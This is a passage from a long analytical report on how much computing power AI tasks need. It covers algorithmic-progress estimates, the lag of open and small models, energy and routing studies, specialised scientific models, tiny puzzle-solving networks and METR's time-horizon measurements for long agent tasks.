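A small model can also make up for its size by doing more computation on each question. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) distinguishes between writing a longer chain of reasoning and making several separate attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, at least one of n attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. A model that solves a problem 10% of the time would then have a 65% chance of producing at least one correct answer in ten attempts, and would need 44 attempts to reach 99%.

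Someone or something still has to pick the correct answer from the model's attempts. A program can do this for code or formal proofs, but checking an essay or a medical opinion may be as hard as writing one. Taking the most common answer requires no checker, but it fails whenever the model's usual answer is wrong.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a December 2025 analysis by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, compares Qwen2.5-72B with the reasoning version of Qwen3-30B-A3B. The newer model came out seven and a half months later and scored higher with about a tenth of the training compute. But it cost more to use, because it wrote many more tokens per answer at a similar price per token. The two models performed about equally well before the later stages of training that taught them to follow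 instructions or reason. Better training methods therefore explain how the newer model matched the older one with a tenth of the compute, and reasoning explains much of its lead.

A model is trained once, but longer reasoning takes extra compute on every question. Each further gain in accuracy also takes much more compute than the last. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues' theory reproduces a pattern seen in experiments, in which accuracy rises in proportion to the logarithm of inference compute. If ten times the compute adds five percentage points, adding another five takes a hundred times the original amount.

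### How fast the required compute falls

Better algorithms and data reduce the compute needed to train a model to a given level of capability. The best-known estimate, from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, is that this compute falls by a factor of about 3 each year. The estimate covers 2012 to 2023 and includes only pre-training, the main stage in which a model learns to predict text. The "Meek Models" argument uses essentially the same figure. If the factor were 6, the gap in that argument would peak after about 2.4 years instead of 3.3.

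The factor of 6 comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They first placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. Their formula gives a model with capability C_m an expected score of σ(α(C_m − D)) on a benchmark of difficulty D, where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100% and α determines how steep it is. They then assumed that capability depends on training compute F as

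C_m = k × ln F + b

where k measures how much extra compute helps and b measures the quality of the algorithms and data. Four models from each of three Llama generations gave an average k of 0.168. Among the most capable models at each date, leaving out distilled ones, b rose by 0.297 a year. The yearly saving in compute is therefore e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

The weak point is k, which depends on just twelve models. The first two Llama generations imply factors of 5 and 4, and Llama 3.1 implies 20. Extra compute seemed to help less in Llama 3.1, so the method attributed more of the recent progress to algorithms. With the statistical uncertainty for each generation included, the factors range from 1 to 50.

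MIRI instead measured what it calls *catch-up* progress, which is how quickly the compute needed for a capability falls after a model first reaches it. For each of several scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, MIRI drew a line through the models that reached that score with less training compute than any earlier model. The median line fell 16-fold a year, and the weighted average was 57-fold a year, which MIRI rounds to 60.

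These estimates differ partly because they cover different things. The 2024 estimate leaves out everything after pre-training, where much recent progress has occurred. Ho and colleagues exclude distilled models, while MIRI includes them because a developer who is catching up will use them. MIRI also uses each model's score at its highest reasoning effort, so some of the apparent saving in training compute is offset by greater use of compute at inference.

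Errors in the data push MIRI's figure up as well. A line through the models that used the least compute is likely to include any model whose compute Epoch AI has underestimated. An early version of the analysis gave a factor of about 200 because the entries for a couple of models were wrong. The results for individual scores range from 2 to 30,000, and the median is a better guide than the average because a few extreme lines can't distort it much. One critic suspected that two very large models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok-3, had produced the high average. Without them the average fell to 44 and the median stayed at 16, and the critic withdrew the objection. The critic and MIRI agreed that a factor of 3 is too low for catch-up progress.

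Epoch AI's best guess in *The least understood driver of AI progress* is a factor of 10, with an 80% chance that the true factor is between 2 and 50. The next table shows how long a large cut in compute would take at each rate. A 700-fold cut would make Grok 4's capability achievable with the compute Meta used for Llama 3 8B.

| Estimate | Yearly factor | Years for a 10-fold cut | Years for a 700-fold cut |
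|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 | 1.3 | 3.7 |
| MIRI, median | 16 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60 | 0.6 | 1.6 |

The last column assumes that the rate holds for years and that a much smaller run can produce the same abilities at all. No one has shown either, so the tenfold figures are safer to use.

### How far behind open and small models are

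The delay between the best models and those that anyone can download is easier to measure. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which uses Ho and colleagues' method, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months and 8 points since January 2026 (Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson, *Open-weight models*, May 2026). Eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months and 7 points, so open models were not closing the gap.

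Some open models reach similar scores with far less training compute. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, scored 148 on the index, close to the 150 GPT-5 had scored the previous August. Epoch AI estimates that training took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP for Kimi K2.5 and about eleven times as much, 6.6 × 10^25, for GPT-5, though it labels the GPT-5 figure speculative.

The four-month figure may be too low. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers can't train on. It concludes that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. That would put open models nearly eight months behind, close to the seven months that Epoch AI found on a visual test about assembling IKEA furniture. But the outside services that run open models for private tests may make them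 perform worse, which would exaggerate the gap.

Some open models are large. Qwen3-235B-A22B needs almost 120 gigabytes of memory even at four bits per parameter. Epoch AI estimates that models that fit on one top gaming card, which costs under $2,500, lag 6 to 12 months behind the leading models. For example, LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B scored 74% on GPQA Diamond in July 2025, seven months after OpenAI's o1 scored 75%. The estimate uses data only up to August 2025. Epoch AI also warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in ordinary use may be longer.

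### Cheaper answers, more expensive records

Falling prices also show this catching up. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token for equal performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. Some estimates are much higher, and MIRI's own check gave a median of 37-fold a year. But price per token is misleading when newer models write longer answers. If tokens become 40 times cheaper while answers become six times longer, the price of an answer falls less than sevenfold.

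*The Price of Progress* (2025), a study whose authors include Gundlach and Thompson of the "Meek Models" paper, avoids this problem by measuring the cost of running a whole benchmark. The cost of reaching a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year, partly because hardware got cheaper and sellers competed. According to MIRI's summary of the study, better algorithms account for about a threefold fall each year. MIRI treats this as modest evidence that its estimate for training may be too high.

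Someone satisfied with last year's best performance can now buy it for a tenth to a fifth of the price. People who always want the highest score get no such discount. *The Price of Progress* also finds that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks has required models that cost more to run. Total spending can rise even while each answer gets cheaper. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues compare this to the Jevons paradox, the nineteenth-century observation that more efficient use of coal led people to burn more of it.

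### What small models owe to large ones

A distilled model looks less efficient if its teacher's training counts too. Suppose training the teacher took 10^25 FLOP and training the student took 3 × 10^23. A developer who had to train both would save no compute. If a hundred such students shared one teacher, each student's share of the total would be 4 × 10^23 FLOP, and distillation would save compute again. Generating the training text also takes compute. A teacher with 200 billion active parameters would use another 4 × 10^22 FLOP to produce 100 billion tokens.

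Epoch AI points out that estimates of algorithmic progress usually leave out the large teacher model's compute, so they count some of it as an efficiency gain for the small model. It is hard to know how much. Ho and colleagues got similar results when they included distilled models, which suggests that distillation isn't the main cause of the trend. But developers often don't disclose whether they used a teacher, so some of the models that Ho and colleagues treated as undistilled may have been distilled too.

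The other methods (quantisation, mixture-of-experts designs, longer training and retrieval) do not need a larger model as a teacher, although the text for longer training increasingly comes from other models. Small developers still depend on large ones to learn which methods work. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a review by University of Chicago researchers, who found that the largest algorithmic advances needed large amounts of compute to develop and test, so a small laboratory could adopt them but would have struggled to discover them.

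How much this matters depends on what the small model is for. A hospital that wants a model to summarise letters needs a good teacher model only once. If large-scale training stopped tomorrow, the hospital's model would still work, and the hospital could still use today's open-weight teachers. A company that wants its small model to stay six months behind the leaders needs someone to keep training better large models and selling access to them or releasing them. Owners can also cut off that access. MIRI cites reports that Anthropic stopped OpenAI's employees from using Claude.

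### Wider access and a moving frontier

Better algorithms help large developers as well as small ones. In 2024, Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown described two effects of these improvements. The *access effect* lets more people reach a fixed level of performance, and the *performance effect* lets everyone do more with the compute they have. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses their work to argue that anyone monitoring AI training would have to watch smaller and smaller amounts of hardware.

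Suppose one developer trains with 10^24 FLOP and another with 5 × 10^26, and algorithms improve sixfold in a year. With the same compute, the smaller developer can then match a model that would have taken 6 × 10^24 FLOP a year earlier. The larger one can match a model that would have taken 3 × 10^27, far beyond any known training run. The ratio between the two figures is still 500. If the larger developer also increases its training compute fivefold, the yearly growth that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives for the largest models, the ratio rises to 2,500.

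Better algorithms may help smaller developers less than larger ones. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Epoch AI describes experiments that compared the transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM in training runs of 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient in runs of 3 × 10^16 FLOP. These runs were tiny, and the pattern may not continue at the scale of commercial models.

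On the simpler assumption that both developers benefit equally, the smaller one would need about three and a half years at a factor of 6, or just over two years at a factor of 16, to reach the larger one's starting point. New abilities, including dangerous ones, would therefore usually appear first at the developers with the most compute. Pilz, Heim and Brown conclude that these developers have a particular duty to test their models and share what they find, because governments can use the time before others catch up to prepare.

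## Everyday and specialised tasks that small models handle

Most of what people ask chatbots is easier than the questions in graduate-level tests, and many jobs outside chat need no language model at all. *Intelligence per Watt*, by researchers at Stanford University and Together AI, is the largest study of everyday questions and the source of this report's limit of 20 billion active parameters for a small model. The evidence on translation, image labelling, forecasting and other narrow jobs comes from separate tests, many of them on systems with well under a billion parameters.

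### A million questions

Saad-Falcon and colleagues collected just over a million queries. Almost half were English prompts from WildChat, a collection of messages people had typed into ChatGPT. Most of the others came from NaturalReasoning, a set of questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and other subjects. The team added 12,000 questions from MMLU-Pro and 26,500 from SuperGPQA, which covers 285 graduate-level disciplines. They gave each query, with no follow-up, to more than 20 small models available in October 2025, and compared the small models with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the frontier models of the time.

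A model succeeded on a question with a known answer if it gave that answer. Chat prompts have no answer key, so a judge model compared each reply with one from Qwen3-235B, a much larger open-weight model. The reply counted as a success if the judge rated it equal or better.

The study's best-known result is that small models can handle 88.7% of the queries. This figure assumes someone picks the best small model for each query after seeing how all of them did. The best single model, GPT-OSS-120B, succeeded on 71.3%.

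| Test set | GPT-OSS-120B alone | Best small model for each query, chosen with hindsight | Best single frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (chat) | 88.9% | 97.8% | 89.5% |
| NaturalReasoning | 64.9% | 88.3% | 82.9% |
| MMLU-Pro | 80.4% | 92.4% | 87.4% |
| SuperGPQA | 51.5% | 77.0% | 66.5% |

Choosing a model for each question after seeing the answer can greatly raise scores on multiple-choice tests. If 20 models guessed independently among ten options, at least one would be right 88% of the time, because 1 − 0.9^20 = 0.88. Real models do far better than guessing and tend to make the same mistakes, so luck explains only part of the scores in the third column. But users can't benefit from that luck unless they already know the answer.

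In one-to-one comparisons, the frontier model leads on all four sets, by less than a point in chat and by 18 points on NaturalReasoning. The paper describes small models as beating frontier models on three of the sets, but that result compares a pool of small models, chosen with hindsight, with figures that match the scores of single frontier models.

The overall figures also give each test set about equal weight, although WildChat has over 40 times as many queries as MMLU-Pro. The chat row is more relevant to someone who mainly wants help with emails and stories, and the second row is more relevant to someone who wants physics problems solved.

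The best small model of 2023, Mixtral 8x7B, succeeded on 23.2% of queries, and Llama 3.1 8B reached 48.7% in 2024. Better training explains much of the rise, but the computers also had more memory. The team paired the 2023 model with a graphics card that has 24 gigabytes of memory and the 2025 model with an Apple desktop that has 128. People whose computers have less memory can run GPT-OSS-20B, which averaged 66.7% in the team's comparison of models, or Qwen3-14B, which averaged 60.2%. Qwen3-4B, which is small enough for a phone, scored about 50%.

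### How far to trust the chat result

A small model's answer can tie with Qwen3-235B's and still be wrong. If both models give the same wrong date for a battle, the small model's answer counts as a success. The paper also names different judges, GPT-4o in one appendix and Qwen3-235B in another. If the judge was Qwen3-235B, it was marking comparisons with its own answers.

Another reason for caution is that GPT-5 scored only 81.9% on the same chat test, seven points below GPT-OSS-120B, a smaller model from the same company. The judge may have preferred a certain style, or most of the prompts may have been too easy to distinguish good models. Nearly half of the prompts concerned arts, entertainment and media, where many answers are acceptable. The test supports the claim that a small model's reply to an everyday prompt is usually about as good as a large model's, but it doesn't show which of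 two strong models is better.

### Technical questions and longer jobs

Small models did worst in technical fields. Even with hindsight, they handled only about 60% of questions in architecture and engineering, compared with over 93% in creative fields. On reasoning questions alone, they handled 41% in engineering, but the same pool of models handled 99% of chat prompts on engineering subjects. The difficulty of a question therefore matters more than its field.

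That breakdown puts the share of NaturalReasoning questions that at least one small model could solve at 63.0%, but the main results in the table above put it at 88.3%. The lower figure can't cover the same models and questions, because GPT-OSS-120B alone solved 64.9%. Until someone resolves the conflict, the single-model scores are safer to rely on than either hindsight figure.

The study's appendix on multi-step tasks uses 165 tasks from GAIA, which tests general assistants that can use tools, and 80 from Terminal-Bench, in which a model uses a computer's command line. The strongest model the team ran on the Apple desktop, MiniMax-M2.5, completed 14.2% of the GAIA tasks and 37.5% of the Terminal-Bench tasks. On a server with eight H100 chips, the same model completed 16.4% and 39.7%.

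These differences are within the margin of error, so moving a model from a server to a desktop had little effect on accuracy. But the appendix compares machines rather than small and frontier models, and the absolute scores are low. An assistant that fails six out of seven tasks is inadequate even if it fails almost as often on better hardware. Saad-Falcon and colleagues call the experiment a sanity check.

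### Energy on a phone, a desktop and a server

The study is named after a measure that divides a model's accuracy by the power the chip draws. Accuracy per watt rose 5.3-fold between 2023 and 2025. Accuracy itself rose 3.1-fold, and power draw fell from about 290 watts to about 170, which accounts for the remaining factor of 1.7.

Power is energy per second, so a slow chip can score well on this measure and still use a lot of energy. The next table shows the team's results for Qwen3-4B with four-bit parameters. The energy column is power multiplied by time.

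| Machine | Accuracy | Power | Time per query | Energy per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 16 Pro | 38.0% | 9.5 W | 37 s | 350 J |
| Apple M4 Max desktop | 44.5% | 240 W | 3.5 s | 840 J |
| NVIDIA RTX 6000 Ada workstation card | 44.5% | 220 W | 2.5 s | 550 J |

The phone uses less than half the desktop's energy, but its owner waits ten times as long and gets a somewhat less accurate answer.

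A data centre can run the same model more efficiently than a desktop. When both handled one query at a time, NVIDIA's B200 chip delivered 1.6 to 2.3 times as much accuracy per joule as the M4 Max. Handling 64 queries together improved the B200's accuracy per joule another 11- to 20-fold, because the chip fetches each parameter once for the whole batch. A person asking one question at a time on a desktop can't batch queries this way. Running a model at home may protect privacy or avoid a subscription, but it saves energy only if the model is smaller.

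### Routing

*Routing* sends each query to the cheapest model expected to handle it. The router, itself a small program, may compare the query with earlier ones whose outcomes were recorded, or estimate how likely each model is to succeed.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues simulated a day's traffic of 80.2 million queries. A router could send each query to one of four small models on Apple desktops (Qwen3-4B, 8B and 14B, and GPT-OSS-20B) or to Qwen3-235B on an H200 server chip that handled 16 queries at a time. The team assumed the small models could answer 80.7% of the queries correctly, the average of 98.4% for chat questions and 63.0% for reasoning questions in its breakdowns.

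| Router | Energy saved | Computing work saved | Cost saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 80.4% | 77.3% | 73.8% |
| Right 80% of the time | 64.3% | 61.8% | 59.0% |
| Right 60% of the time | 48.4% | 46.7% | 44.5% |

All savings are relative to sending every query to Qwen3-235B. A router accuracy of 80% is realistic, since the paper cites earlier work in which routers reached 70% to 85% on real workloads.

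Each figure in the middle row is about 80% of the corresponding figure in the first row (80% of 80.4% is 64.3%, for example), because the simulation sends every misrouted query to the large model. A routing mistake therefore wastes some energy but never produces a worse answer.

Real routers also mistakenly send some hard queries to small models. Suppose a router classifies 80% of easy queries and 80% of hard queries correctly. About 19 of every 100 queries need the large model, and the router would send about four of those to a small model that would get them wrong. Over the simulated day, that adds up to about 3 million wrong answers, which the simulation doesn't count. An operator can tune the router to send doubtful cases to the large model, but this reduces the saving.

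Another arrangement, a *cascade*, sends each query to the small model first and to the large model only if the small model's answer fails a check. If the small model costs a tenth as much and its answers pass 80% of the time, the average cost per query is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3 of the large model's, a saving of 70%. Cascades suit work that a program can check, such as code with tests.

### Translation, images and speech

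In *Small is Sufficient*, da Silva Barros, Giroire and colleagues (2025) compared models for the tasks that account for 97% of downloads on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. These tasks range from translation to forecasting. For each one, they identified the highest-scoring model and a second, "energy-efficient" model, which had the highest score per parameter among those that scored less than 5% below the top model. Where no model met that condition, they accepted a larger loss, of up to 18%.

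Translation from English to German is one of the clearest cases. T5-large, with 738 million parameters, scored 32.0 on BLEU, which measures how many sequences of words a translation shares with a human reference. T5-11B, with 15 times as many parameters, scored 32.1. The smaller model used 111 joules to translate one short sentence, and the larger one used 442. A user who accepts T5-11B's translations has almost no reason to choose it over T5-large. BLEU scores can't establish whether either model is good enough, because they hardly change when a translation drops the word "not".

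For labelling photographs, the efficient model has 21 million parameters and used about 3.8 joules per image, while the best model has 305 million and used 11. Both have an accuracy of 0.9 in the paper's table, but that rounding can hide a real difference. If the large model labels 90% of images correctly, a small one that labels 85.5% correctly would still meet the 5% rule. Errors would rise from 10 to 14.5 per 100 images, or by almost half. That wouldn't matter to someone sorting holiday photos, but it might matter to a factory that uses the labels to reject faulty parts.

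In speech recognition, Whisper-base, with 73 million parameters, used 81% less energy than NVIDIA's Canary-1B, but how much worse it performs is less clear. In the paper's text, the larger model is only 7.8% better, while the scores in its table, 29.5 and 33.3, differ by 13%. Buyers should therefore measure the errors on their own recordings.

Some of the smallest adequate models forecast series of measurements. On a test of predicting the oil temperature of an electricity transformer, a model with 616,000 parameters had the same rounded score as one with 14 million and used 93% less energy. The trade-off was much less favourable in mathematics, where the efficient model used 36% less energy than the best one but scored almost a fifth lower (18.2 against 22.3).

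### What switching would save overall

Da Silva Barros and colleagues estimate that if everyone switched from the models they use now to the efficient one for each task, energy use would fall by 27.8%, with savings on individual tasks ranging from 1% to 98%. Average scores would rise by 4%, because some popular models are both larger and worse than the efficient choice. If everyone used the best model for every task, energy use would rise by 111%. Switching from the best models to the efficient ones would cut energy use by 66% on average and scores by 3.9%. The saving from current use is smaller because many people already use small models.

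The direction of these results is more reliable than their size. The team estimated usage from downloads and website visits, but one download may serve a student's experiment or a product with millions of users. It also couldn't measure every model, so it assumed that energy grows as a power of the number of parameters and fitted this curve to measurements of just two models for each task. The median exponent was 0.59, so a model ten times larger uses about four times the energy.

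The models are also old. T5 dates from about 2020, the best text generator in the comparison is Qwen2-72B, and reasoning models are missing. Newer small models would probably make switching more attractive. The energy gap between large and small models could also have widened, because today's best systems may write thousands of tokens before they answer. The 27.8% is best read as an estimate for the mix of models that people downloaded around 2024.

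### Weather, proteins, tables and scans

Some of the most useful scientific systems took little computing power to train by the standards of language models. GraphCast, a weather model from Google DeepMind, has 37 million parameters. *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) reports that training it took about four weeks on 32 of Google's TPU v4 chips. In that time, the chips could have performed at most about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, 3% of the training total for Llama 3 8B. GraphCast makes a ten-day global forecast in under a minute on one chip, and it beat the leading conventional forecast on 90% of 1,380 measures. It still relies on conventional systems for a description of the current weather.

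AlphaFold 2, which predicts a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids, took even less computing power to train. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) used 128 TPU v3 cores for about 11 days, or at most 8 × 10^21 FLOP, as reported in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*. In a blind contest, its median error in the position of a protein's backbone was about one ångström, roughly the width of an atom, compared with 2.8 for the next-best method. It works less well for proteins with few known relatives. Needing so little computing power also puts biological models within reach of people who might misuse them, which bears on whether smaller systems are safer.

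*Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2025) describes TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables, such as whether a customer will cancel a contract. Training it on about 130 million artificial tables took two weeks on eight gaming graphics cards. On tables with up to 10,000 rows, TabPFN did better in 2.8 seconds than a combination of standard methods did after four hours of tuning. It was not designed for larger tables.

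In medical imaging, there is a rarer kind of evidence from a randomised trial of more than 100,000 women in Sweden. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) compared ordinary breast screening with screening in which a specialised AI system sorted the scans and marked suspicious areas. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and had 44% fewer scans to read. The trial shows that a system built for one kind of scan can improve care while doctors make the decisions, but it didn't test how little computing power would be enough.

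These systems have narrow inputs, plenty of training examples and a clear measure of success. GraphCast learned from decades of weather records, and AlphaFold 2 learned from protein structures that laboratories had determined over many years. A small computing budget achieves little in a field where nobody has collected such data.

### Puzzle-solving networks with a few million parameters

Much smaller networks can solve some puzzles that large language models failed to solve. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) introduced the Tiny Recursive Model, which has two layers and at most 7 million parameters in its main versions. It makes up for its small size by reusing the same layers. The model holds the question, a draft answer and a set of working numbers. In each round, it updates the working numbers six times and then revises the answer once. Three rounds make one improvement step,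 which uses as much computation as 3 × (6 + 1) × 2 = 42 layers. The model takes up to 16 steps.

After training on 1,000 very hard Sudoku puzzles, a version with 5 million parameters solved 87.4% of 423,000 new ones. DeepSeek's R1, with 671 billion parameters, solved none. The small model's score fell to 79.5% with twice as many layers and proportionally fewer repetitions. Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects that the network with more layers memorised its few training examples.

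The same work covers ARC-AGI, a family of puzzles in which two or three pairs of coloured grids illustrate a rule and the solver has to apply it to a new grid. The puzzles are easy for people. The Tiny Recursive Model scored 44.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8% on the harder ARC-AGI-2, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 37.0% and 4.9%. Grok 4 scored higher than both, with 66.7% and 16.0%, and all the language models in the comparison date from 2025 or earlier. Training the tiny model took four H100 chips about three days, or some 290 chip-hours, while Meta reported 1.3 million chip-hours for Llama 3 8B. The work won first prize among the papers in the 2025 ARC-AGI competition, according to the competition's report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

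An independent test shows how specialised the network is. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues, 2025) examined a published copy that scored 40% by making 1,000 altered versions of each puzzle, for instance by rotating the grid or swapping colours, and taking the most common answer. With one attempt per puzzle, the score fell to 29.25%.

The model also receives a code that identifies each puzzle. When Roye-Azar and colleagues replaced the codes with blank or random ones, the score fell to zero. They suggest that the code retrieves a stored procedure for that puzzle, though they didn't look inside the network to confirm it. The model never trained on the answers to the test grids, so this isn't simple cheating, but relying on the codes makes the model hard to use on a puzzle it has no code for.

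Repeated passes also contributed less than one might expect from the design. The first pass alone gave 38.25%, and further passes added about two points. *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025) describes handling new puzzles by continuing to train on their example grids during the competition. Scores on ARC-AGI-2 were still in the single or low double digits.

An even smaller system, CompressARC, has 76,000 parameters and no training before it is given a puzzle. It solves a puzzle by searching for the shortest description of the example grids. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that it solves 20% of ARC-AGI-1. That is a remarkable result for research into how little computation abstract reasoning needs, but the score is too low for the system to be a useful tool yet.

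Sometimes the smallest adequate system uses no machine learning. An ordinary search program solves every valid Sudoku, and a standard path-finding program solves every maze. The tiny networks are interesting because they learned from examples, but someone who just wants the puzzle solved doesn't need a system that learned.

### The smallest adequate system found for each task

In the table, "smallest" means the smallest model that the named work tested and found either close to a stronger alternative or good by some outside standard. A smaller, untested model may well be good enough too.

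| Task | Smallest adequate system found | Evidence | Main caveat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday chat and writing | GPT-OSS-120B, under 20 billion active parameters | 88.9% rated equal to or better than Qwen3-235B (Saad-Falcon and colleagues) | A model judged single replies in English |
| Hard technical questions | None found | Best small model trails the frontier by 18 points on NaturalReasoning (Saad-Falcon and colleagues) | Models of October 2025 |
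| English–German translation | T5-large, 738 million | BLEU of 32.0, compared with 32.1 for a model 15 times larger (da Silva Barros and colleagues) | Old models; BLEU misses serious single errors |
| Labelling photographs | TinyViT, 21 million | Within 5% of the best accuracy for a third of the energy (da Silva Barros and colleagues) | Errors could still be almost half as many again |
| Speech recognition | Whisper-base, 73 million, for undemanding uses | 81% less energy than the best model (da Silva Barros and colleagues) | Conflicting figures for lost accuracy |
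| Forecasting transformer temperature | A model with 616,000 parameters | Same rounded score, 93% less energy (da Silva Barros and colleagues) | One data set |
| Ten-day weather forecasts | GraphCast, 37 million | Better on 90% of 1,380 measures (Lam and colleagues) | Needs conventional estimates of current weather |
| Protein structure | AlphaFold 2, at most 8 × 10^21 FLOP | Median backbone error of about one ångström (Jumper and colleagues) | Weaker for proteins with few known relatives |
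| Prediction from small tables | TabPFN, two weeks on eight gaming cards | Beat methods with four hours of tuning (Hollmann and colleagues) | Up to 10,000 rows |
| Breast screening | A specialised system that supports radiologists | 29% more cancers found in a randomised trial (Hernström and colleagues) | Size unknown; doctors make the decisions |
| Sudoku | An ordinary search program | Solves every valid puzzle | The tiny network solves 87% of very hard ones |

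### How to judge whether a small model is enough

Published scores can narrow the choice, but they can't settle it, because the right accuracy depends on what a mistake costs. The expected cost of a task is the price of running the model plus the error rate multiplied by the cost of an error. A larger model is worth its price if

cost of an error > (extra price per task) / (reduction in error rate)

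At the August 2025 prices listed by Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 500 tokens of output cost $0.00007 from GPT-OSS-20B and $0.00044 from Qwen3-235B. If the larger model makes two fewer errors per 100 tasks of that length, it is worth the higher price whenever an error costs more than about two cents, which is less than the cost of a minute of an employee's time. For a single user with ordinary questions, a small model therefore makes sense on price only if it is practically as accurate, though privacy, speed or working offline may justify it anyway. Price can justify a less accurate model when a company processes billions of items and a mistake costs almost nothing, as in tagging photos for search.

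Once the acceptable error rate is fixed, the most efficient way to find the right system is to test the smallest candidate first and move up until one passes. The first candidate should be an ordinary program, if one could do the job. People who start with a large model tend to stop too early, because once it works they have no reason to try smaller ones. Candidates should be ordered by memory and energy use, since parameter counts can mislead. For example, Qwen3-14B needs 7 gigabytes for its parameters at four bits each, while Qwen3-4B needs 8 gigabytes at sixteen bits each. In these forms, they scored 49.0% and 48.5% on SuperGPQA, respectively.

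The test cases should come from the job itself, in the proportions in which they occur, and the tests should use the same compressed version of the model that people will use. Ruling out rare errors takes many cases. If a model makes no errors in n independent cases, its true error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. A model with a perfect score on 30 cases could still have an error rate of almost 10%, and showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 cases without an error.

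An average can also hide poor results on the cases that matter. In law, GPT-OSS-120B succeeded on 87% of chat prompts, 62% of MMLU-Pro questions and 44% of SuperGPQA questions. A law firm that looked only at the chat figure would expect about one failure in eight, but might get more than one in two on its hardest work. It should count failures separately for each kind of question, and separate those that would harm a client from those that would waste a few minutes. It should also consider whether anyone would notice a failure. A model that returns no answer to a tenth of its questions may be more useful to the firm than one that returns a convincing wrong answer to a twentieth, because a lawyer can take over straight away when an answer is missing.

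## Tasks where more computing power still decides the result

Small models fall furthest behind on long tasks and on problems that nobody has solved before. The largest developers have the best results on recent tests of long autonomous tasks, research mathematics, operating a computer and cybersecurity. It is less clear whether they lead because they used more compute for training, because their models use more compute while working, or because their training methods are better.

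### Long tasks and the time horizon

METR measures the difficulty of a task by how long a human expert takes to do it. A model's *time horizon* is the task length at which METR predicts that the model will succeed with a given reliability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. Hired experts attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR averages their successful times. The model then makes six attempts at each task, and METR fits a curve to the results:

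success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a task takes a person, h is the 50% horizon, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours. When the model succeeds, it is typically several times faster than that.

The horizon is much shorter when a higher success rate is required. For Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and only 27 minutes at 80%. Those two figures imply a β of about 0.58, which would put the 90% horizon just under 7 minutes and the 99% horizon at about 7 seconds. The 99% figure is only an illustration. METR doesn't publish one because measuring it would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort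 the result.

This is partly because errors compound. An agent (a model that acts through tools) that gets each step right 99% of the time has only a 37% chance (0.99^100) of completing 100 steps without an error. A 50% chance requires 99.31% accuracy per step, and an 80% chance requires 99.78%, which means about a third as many errors. If halving errors takes 49 to 87 times the effective compute, as estimated earlier, going from a 50% to an 80% chance would take roughly 600 to 1,500 times as much.

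Compounding alone, though, would give Opus 4.5 an 80% horizon of about an hour and a half, more than three times the measured one. Tasks of equal length also differ in difficulty. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A business whose work resembles the first group can rely on the model for tasks longer than the 80% horizon, but it has to test the model on its own work to know whether it can.

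Agents can also repair mistakes. An agent with 99% success per step finishes 100 steps 82% of the time if it catches and corrects four out of five errors. Checking takes inference compute, but here it has the same effect as cutting the original error rate from 1% to 0.2%. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) supports the emphasis on sustained work, reporting that agents seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with the skills for single steps.

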